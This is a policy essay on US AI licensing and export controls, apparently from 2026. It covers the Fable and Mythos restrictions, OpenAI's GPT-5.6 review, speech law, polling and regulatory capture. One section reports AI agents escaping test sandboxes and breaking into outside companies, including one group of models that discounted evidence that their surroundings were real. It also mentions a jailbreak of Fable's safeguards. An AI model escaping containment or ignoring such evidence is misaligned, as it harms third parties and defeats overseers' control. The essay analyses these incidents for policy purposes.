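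The Amazon report doesn't account for the restriction on Mythos, because Mythos's vetted users didn't need to bypass Fable's safeguards. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That would be a good reason to restrict Mythos, but this report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

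The government appears never to have published its assessment. Bloomberg obtained the letter four days after Lutnick sent it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision reflected the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications (S&P Global (2026)). That helps explain how the government acted so quickly, but it also meant that the evidence had to convince fewer people.

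### Eighteen days without the models

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which referred to "diversion risks" and to commitments from Anthropic on future releases. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Fable returned the next day. Both times he removed the requirement instead of granting a licence, so the episode provides no example of an official judging an application against a standard.

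The main change to Fable was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If one coding request in 100,000 came from an attacker, and the filter wrongly blocked an extra 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would block about 1,000 more harmless requests for every attack it might catch. An older model answers the blocked requests, with some loss of quality.

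Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. It began giving outside reports more attention and started a programme for submitting possible jailbreaks. These changes may matter more than the filter because they apply to future models.

Nobody seems to have estimated what the shutdown cost users. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, claimed that each day without Fable reduced its chances of survival (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). But Fable had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models still worked. If, hypothetically, a million people had each lost $5 a day by using the next best model, the 18-day shutdown would have cost them $90 million. That would be worth it if the shutdown made a $10 billion attack even one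 percentage point less likely, but not if attackers could do equally well with other models.

The shutdown also took Mythos away from the organisations using it to find and repair flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A delay for that purpose makes sense, but there is no public count of the systems the government repaired during it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did nothing to improve safety.

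One episode can't show whether the shutdown prevented an attack. Even if public access to such a model caused one serious attack a year on average, the chance of an attack in any 18-day period would be only about 5 per cent. June was therefore likely to pass without a serious attack, with or without the order.

A release licence would have moved the dispute to before 9 June, when no customer depended on Fable. But it might not have changed the decision. Anthropic had already spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Officials deciding on 8 June would probably have approved the release on that evidence and learned about the Amazon report afterwards. A licensing law would therefore need rules for reopening a decision, including how serious a new finding must be to justify withdrawing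 a model.

### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, news emerged that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model the next day to about 20 government-approved companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

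After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. The company had agreed to the limits as the quickest route to a wide release, but it objected to making the process permanent because the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

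A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). That seems legally correct. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that, according to the government, refused a request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

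A voluntary review backed by that threat works much like a release licence, except that the applicant has no published standard, no deadline and no clear right of appeal. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want a process set out in law, and the MONITOR Act would create one.

The GPT-5.6 case also suggests that a review before release is less disruptive than a recall, since nobody lost a tool they had started using. It is unclear whether the extra testing made the model safer. OpenAI had been showing it to the government for a month before the limited launch, and there is no public sign that the 13 days of extra testing changed it.

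### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order had a legal problem because Fable's users never receive a copy of the model. The weights stay on servers, and only users' requests and the model's answers cross a border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology.

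Export rules also cover some transfers inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would probably qualify. But the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's answer as a release of the model.

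The government could reply that a foreign company can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese developers doing this. However, the rule on transfers inside the country excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot one.

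Another argument is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. In an example from Just Security, a model might write code for a missile guidance system. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers such dangerous output. That could justify requiring better filters, or blocking everyone if the filters don't work. But if the filters work, it wouldn't justify stopping a Canadian from using Fable to summarise a contract.

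In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't cover such use. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from listed countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the notice process that the law requires for new controls on emerging technology.

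No court has ruled on these questions. Legion sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government's theory therefore remains untested, and the next developer to receive such a letter will have to decide quickly whether to obey it.

Export law is a poor basis for licensing in other ways too. It exempts software that is already widely available, so it may be least effective against published weights. It also hardly applies to a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff and sends nothing abroad. A training licence would almost certainly need a new statute.

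### Software as speech

American courts considered licences for software in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a military risk. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him the program counted as a munition and he needed a licence to export it. Under later Commerce Department rules, putting such a program online could count as an export if foreigners could access it.

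In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, which American courts rarely accept. To survive, such a licence needs a short, fixed time limit and quick review by a court, and the government must go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules set a 90-day limit, but it did not apply once an application reached the President, and no court could review the final decision.

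The court later withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent. In 2000, another appeals court also held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to a lower court because the government had changed the rules in the meantime.

These cases help AI developers less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. Fletcher relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, but nobody can read billions of model weights and learn an idea from them. In that respect weights are more like object code. Developers and users have a stronger free-speech claim for a model's answers, which are often ordinary prose. Fletcher also rejected the argument that software loses all protection because it performs a function as well as expressing ideas.

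The safeguards required by the First Amendment are a more useful guide for drafting a licence. Lutnick's letter was in force "until further notice", left it to Anthropic to apply and had no published standard. A statute could instead publish the grounds for refusal, give officials 60 days to decide and let a judge review the decision within two weeks. Developers would want those terms even if the First Amendment did not require them.

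A training licence might be easier to defend in court than a release licence. Fletcher contrasted the encryption rules with building permits, which a newspaper may need for a new printing press but which give officials little chance to censor the paper. Checking that a data centre can resist thieves is similar to requiring a building permit, while refusing permission because of what a model might say about politics would be much closer to censorship.

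### Models that escaped during tests

The Commerce Department's order concerned a product on sale, but the clearest harm to outsiders that summer came from tests. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and learned that an OpenAI agent was responsible only when OpenAI came forward five days later. Lau and colleagues report that the agent had also compromised a client of the technology company Modal. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

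*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth case. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

The table compares how far three policies could have prevented each event.

| Event | Release licence | Rule on training and internal testing | Better-funded containment research |
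|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon finds a way round Fable's safeguards | Possibly, if reviewers had found it first | Unlikely | Unlikely; research on safeguards would be more relevant |
| OpenAI's agent breaks into Hugging Face | No; it happened during a test | Yes, if the rule required complete isolation from outside networks | Possibly, if OpenAI had adopted the results |
| Anthropic's models break into outside companies | No; these were tests too | Yes, if someone had to check the connection first | Unlikely; disconnecting a network needs no new science |

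A testing rule that only required a sandbox would have changed nothing, because OpenAI already had one. A stricter rule could require any test of hacking skills with safeguards off to run on machines with no physical route to the internet. That would make some tests less realistic, because real attackers go online. The rule would also have to cover contractors, since Anthropic's mistake involved a partner.

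Research could reduce that loss of realism, for instance by building a convincing imitation of the internet inside a sealed network, or a sandbox that a skilled model can't escape. OpenAI's case is a good argument for funding such work, because its agent got past the containment the company had chosen. A checklist would mainly have been enough in Anthropic's case, since an engineer who tried to load a public website before each test would have noticed the open connection within seconds.

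Research on the models' behaviour might have helped in both companies' cases. A model that stopped and asked when its surroundings looked real would provide a second safeguard if someone made a mistake with the network. Nobody can yet guarantee that behaviour, so funding research on it makes more sense than requiring it by law.

These incidents show that testing can harm outsiders, but not how often it does. Companies disclosed them voluntarily, or after a victim had noticed, and nobody has published the number of similar tests that ended safely. Four escapes in 40 tests would justify stopping the tests until the companies had rebuilt their systems, while four in 40,000 might justify little more than the checklist. If companies had to report both escapes and the total number of tests, officials would know the escape rate.

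### A secret framework and a public accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by its deadline in early August but decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework, while smaller developers didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

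Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer who knew them could train a model to hide its abilities, but there is much less reason to keep the deadlines, confidentiality terms or application process secret. CAISI, which does the testing, had also lost its director, Chris Fall. He left in July after three months in the job, during which he had joined the talks over Anthropic's models.

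On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. They promised four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a review by the board of directors. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the standards "morally binding". On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group's report on the risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, which is around the start of February.

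The accord got a timetable on 3 December, when members of the SI Force met the six companies. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. It should also announce by then a process for monitoring its models, partly to stop them from entering computer systems unexpectedly, as they did in July. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold their first board reviews by the same date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

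It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but this is weak evidence that the audit will be good. Four weeks is a short time to find people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the company, and the White House has announced no penalty for missing the deadline. The promises may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps to lead the SI Force, can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised an audit it had never carried out could face such action.

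Scott Kupor, the group's vice chair, has said the government won't simply take the companies' word for their safety work. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check the results, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. For that to work, the auditors would need to see failed tests and near misses as well as written policies, and the government would need enough experts to check a sample of the auditors' work. An auditor who learned in January that a test environment was connected to the internet could prevent another break-in, but only if the company had agreed to stop the test.

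## Surveys, stated positions and the charge of regulatory capture

Verasight (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, while Fable and Mythos were still unavailable. It found that 81 per cent would let federal officials block the release of any AI system deemed risky, but only 30 per cent trusted the government more than developers such as Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. At least 51 per cent would therefore let officials block releases without trusting their judgement more than the companies'.

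### Support for prior approval

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, asked the question closest to a release licence. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73 per cent chose mandatory safety and security measures together with approval from a government board before deployment. Another 7 per cent preferred to place all regulation on users, and 20 per cent were unsure. The question had no option for people who wanted security standards without an approval board, so the 73 per cent probably includes some who would oppose a licence. Both this question and Verasight's are about releasing a model, and support for licensing a training run could be quite different.

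The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a broader survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Asked about government regulation of AI, 65 per cent said there had been "too little", 8 per cent "too much" and 26 per cent "about the right amount". The "too little" share was 77 per cent among Democrats and 53 per cent among Republicans. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43 per cent wanted more regulation.

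When the centre repeated the question between 16 June and 19 July, 68 per cent answered "too little" (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds*, 2026). Two samples of this size can easily differ by three points by chance, so the Fable shutdown made no clear difference to demand for regulation. The survey ended two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, so it doesn't capture reactions to the admission.

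People who want more regulation may have a disclosure law in mind, or a ban. In Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), 57 per cent of 2,840 voters supported significant regulation of AI, compared with 61 per cent for pharmaceuticals and 47 per cent for airlines. These figures do not show that voters want a drug-style licence for AI. Support was probably lower for airlines because people feel safe on planes, and few of them would want to abolish aircraft certification.

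Wording also affects whom people want in charge. In that April survey, 43 per cent said AI companies should be responsible for AI safety, 28 per cent said the government and 26 per cent an independent third party. Two months later, 49 per cent of Verasight's respondents wanted the government rather than technology companies to have the final say on safety standards. The two answers are compatible, because companies can be responsible for safety under standards the government sets.

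### Slowing down, pausing and falling behind China

Answers to questions about speed vary widely with the alternative offered. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, most voters preferred a careful approach even when pollsters gave competition with China as the reason for moving quickly. But hardly anyone favours carelessness, and a pause is a much bigger step. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that fewer than half of Americans chose a pause when Politico's pollsters offered one in September 2026. *Trump and AI*, a survey from the same week, found far more support for "safety" when the only alternative was "innovation". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports answers to a simpler question about pace, and Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) provides an early comparison.

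The table gives the choices as the pollsters or news reports describe them.

| Source | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 1,001 voters, 18–21 July 2023 | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72 per cent slow down; 8 per cent speed up |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 per cent careful; 20 per cent rapid |
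| The Blaze | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48 per cent pause; 31 per cent continue; 22 per cent don't know |
| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters, 15–16 September 2026 | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76 per cent safety; 12 per cent innovation; 11 per cent not sure |
| Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64 per cent too quickly; 8 per cent too slowly; about 25 per cent right |

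In December, a poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Support for a pause was similar abroad. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian account of the Politico poll, puts it at 45 to 51 per cent across the United States, Canada and four European countries. The pause option described AI as already advanced enough, so someone who wanted much better AI after a year of safety work may have hesitated to choose it.

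Competition with China makes the American results harder to interpret. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents in the Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce that risk. Nearly half of Trump's voters opposed giving up the lead even if keeping it meant taking risks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on 2,051 adults surveyed the same week, found that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also want to develop it faster than China does. The United States can do both only if China slows down too, which would require a verified agreement that is still very difficult to reach.

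Polls that repeat the same question suggest that concern about AI has not eased. The share of voters who told Fox News they were very or extremely worried about AI rose by seven points in the two years to December 2025, to 63 per cent. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, from January 2026, found that 63 per cent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. The 72 per cent who wanted to slow down in 2023 and the 48 per cent who wanted a pause in 2026 were answering different questions, so the gap between them does not show that people have relaxed.

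### Research funding and political feasibility

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. In late 2023, about 70 per cent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. The question didn't mention taxes or who should pay, and some respondents could expect to receive funding for that research.

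Someone can reasonably want more safety research, a slower pace and licensing all at once. To find out which instrument people prefer, a pollster would need to state what people would give up for each. For example, the pollster could ask whether they would rather wait three months longer for new models or have the government spend $10 billion a year on security research.

Majority support in surveys makes a law easier to pass, but AI competes with other issues for attention. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which half thought AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last of 13 issues that voters cared about. The survey was for a new group led by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation, so he had no reason to want AI to rank last.

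The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January, but any licensing bill that President Trump vetoed would need two-thirds of both houses. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres and related construction, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. But in an August survey of 1,000 adults about data centres in their communities, 28 per cent raised environmental concerns and only 13 per cent mentioned distrust of AI or its industry. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between spring and summer while demand for AI regulation stayed flat. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence of support for a training licence.

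These surveys can't show whether a licence would work. The public is entitled to decide how much delay or risk to accept, but it doesn't know whether inspectors could detect an undeclared training run.

### What companies, campaigners and politicians want

Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. WLRN reports that in September 2026 Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Models had become much more dangerous by then, and one of OpenAI's had just broken into another company, so Altman had good reasons to change his mind.

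The leading developers would also save money if they all slowed down together. A company that avoided renting the 100,000 chips in the earlier examples for 90 days would save $432 million, and would not fall behind if its rivals did the same. A company therefore gives up much less by supporting a joint slowdown than by slowing down alone, though this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

Companies that publish their weights have a different interest, because they couldn't obey an order to withdraw a model. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing its models, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture regulation. Investors in start-ups, including Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against California's SB 1047. They worried that it would discourage large companies from publishing the models that start-ups build on.

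Safety and consumer groups mostly want binding rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, published a letter to the Senate from a coalition that includes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories call for safety standards set and enforced by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before internal or external deployment. They also ask Congress to let states go further. They do not ask for a training licence or research funding.

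Business groups have been keener on replacing state laws. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed the June draft from Trahan and Obernolte, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticised that provision. A single set of rules is cheaper to follow for a company that sells in every state, particularly if it is milder than the rules it replaces.

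There is more agreement on milder instruments. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said disclosure and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. Audit requirements are therefore easier to pass into law, though perhaps partly because they leave companies free to proceed.

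President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Yet his administration had already ordered one developer to restrict its models and asked another to limit a launch. Other Republicans are more wary of the industry. Boursorama's *L'audition de Jensen Huang donne un premier aperçu d'un enjeu pour 2028*, a French version of a Reuters newsletter, reports that Vice President JD Vance warned of robots turning Americans into wage slaves. Rich Silicon Valley investors helped Vance's political career, so he may find it hard to act on that warning. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has broken with Trump by calling for stronger consumer protection and limits on data centres.

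Senator Josh Hawley has gone furthest among Republicans, proposing with Richard Blumenthal that developers submit frontier models to the Energy Department before deployment. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that the department could nationalise a model it considered too dangerous, and that fewer people would try to advance AI if the government could take the results. The objection to confiscation is serious, but it doesn't apply to a licence that only delays a model.

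Democrats are more united in criticising Trump than in choosing a policy instrument. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that in August possible presidential candidates mostly avoided saying whether they supported Sanders's proposed pause. By December some had plans for taxing AI. Senator Mark Kelly would spend the money on retraining and unemployment benefits, and Senator Ruben Gallego would spend it on public jobs, according to Fakti.bg's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan*. Both plans would help people who lose work, but neither would pay for security research.

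### How a licence could serve the largest developers

Regulatory capture can happen even when everyone is honest about the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence costs a leading developer $300 million a year but keeps out a newcomer that would have taken $1 billion of the leader's annual profit. The leader is $700 million a year better off, even if it asked for licensing only out of concern for safety.

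Guha and colleagues describe a reliance on companies' expertise that makes this result more likely. An agency that needed a list of tests would naturally start with the tests those companies already use. A newcomer with a different but equally safe method would then have to pay for both its own tests and the official ones. Officials who hoped to work for a leading developer later might also be reluctant to refuse it a licence.

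Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing could make AI less safe. They expected training to become so cheap that licensing couldn't stop determined developers, but would still concentrate the market among a few approved developers. Thousands of products would then rely on the same models and share their flaws. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse, a position similar to the argument for funding security research.

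David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that damage start-ups. In 2026 he called Amodei's outline regulatory capture too, Axios reported. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has a financial interest in light rules for start-ups.

Many voters share the suspicion. In Verasight's June survey, 43 per cent thought AI companies design the regulations they propose to benefit themselves. In a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, 81 per cent of Democrats and independents and 74 per cent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy (Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*).

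### What the companies have actually lobbied for

Large developers have mostly fought regulation, which suggests that licensing would not mainly benefit them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act in 2023 while publicly asking for regulation. After Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires only disclosure, the AI industry made him one of its main targets in his unsuccessful run for Congress.

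Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, described a subtler kind of capture in the Vox article. She observed that OpenAI asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above a certain threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. On this view, the danger is that a weak law will prevent a stronger one. The evidence fits West's account better than Sacks's. For example, safety advocates considered Anthropic's leaked draft bill too weak.

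President Trump's objection also conflicts with Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can't both bankrupt the leading developers and protect their profits, although they could shrink the industry while giving the leaders a larger share of it.

Amodei's proposed wait before a new model can help build its successor would hurt the leading developers most, because their rivals could use the time to catch up, so it would be an odd way for Anthropic to seek an advantage. Other parts of the outline would benefit Anthropic more. For instance, a law requiring embedded evaluators would burden it less than a company starting from nothing, because Anthropic already works with them.

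The simplest reply to the charge of regulatory capture is to exempt small developers. The June draft applied its main duties to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which protects start-ups from the fixed cost of compliance. This does less for competition among the largest developers, because a challenger would face the full cost just as it became large enough to threaten the leaders. An exemption based on size also doesn't help a rich company that wants to publish its weights. Application fees in proportion to revenue would help challengers, as would accepting any test method at least as good as the official one.

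The frontier market is already concentrated because training is expensive, so a licence introduced today would exclude few developers that could otherwise compete. It could exclude more as better methods reduce the cost of reaching a given capability. If an agency kept the same costly procedure after a capability had become common, it would protect incumbents and do little for safety. A licensing law could guard against this by ending each requirement after three years unless officials showed it was still needed.

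Large developers could capture research incentives too, by lobbying for a tax credit that pays for security work they already do, or for a purchase commitment whose specification only their own product meets. Critics of the pneumococcal scheme complained that it paid for work already well under way. AI developers have the means to lobby. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that political groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 elections before voting day.

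A captured subsidy mostly wastes public money, while a captured licence can keep a competitor out of the market. A research fund can also do unnoticed harm if it relies on donations from developers and avoids studies that might embarrass them. That would be less likely if the fund reserved part of its budget for attempts to break the donors' safeguards and let people with no ties to those companies choose the projects.
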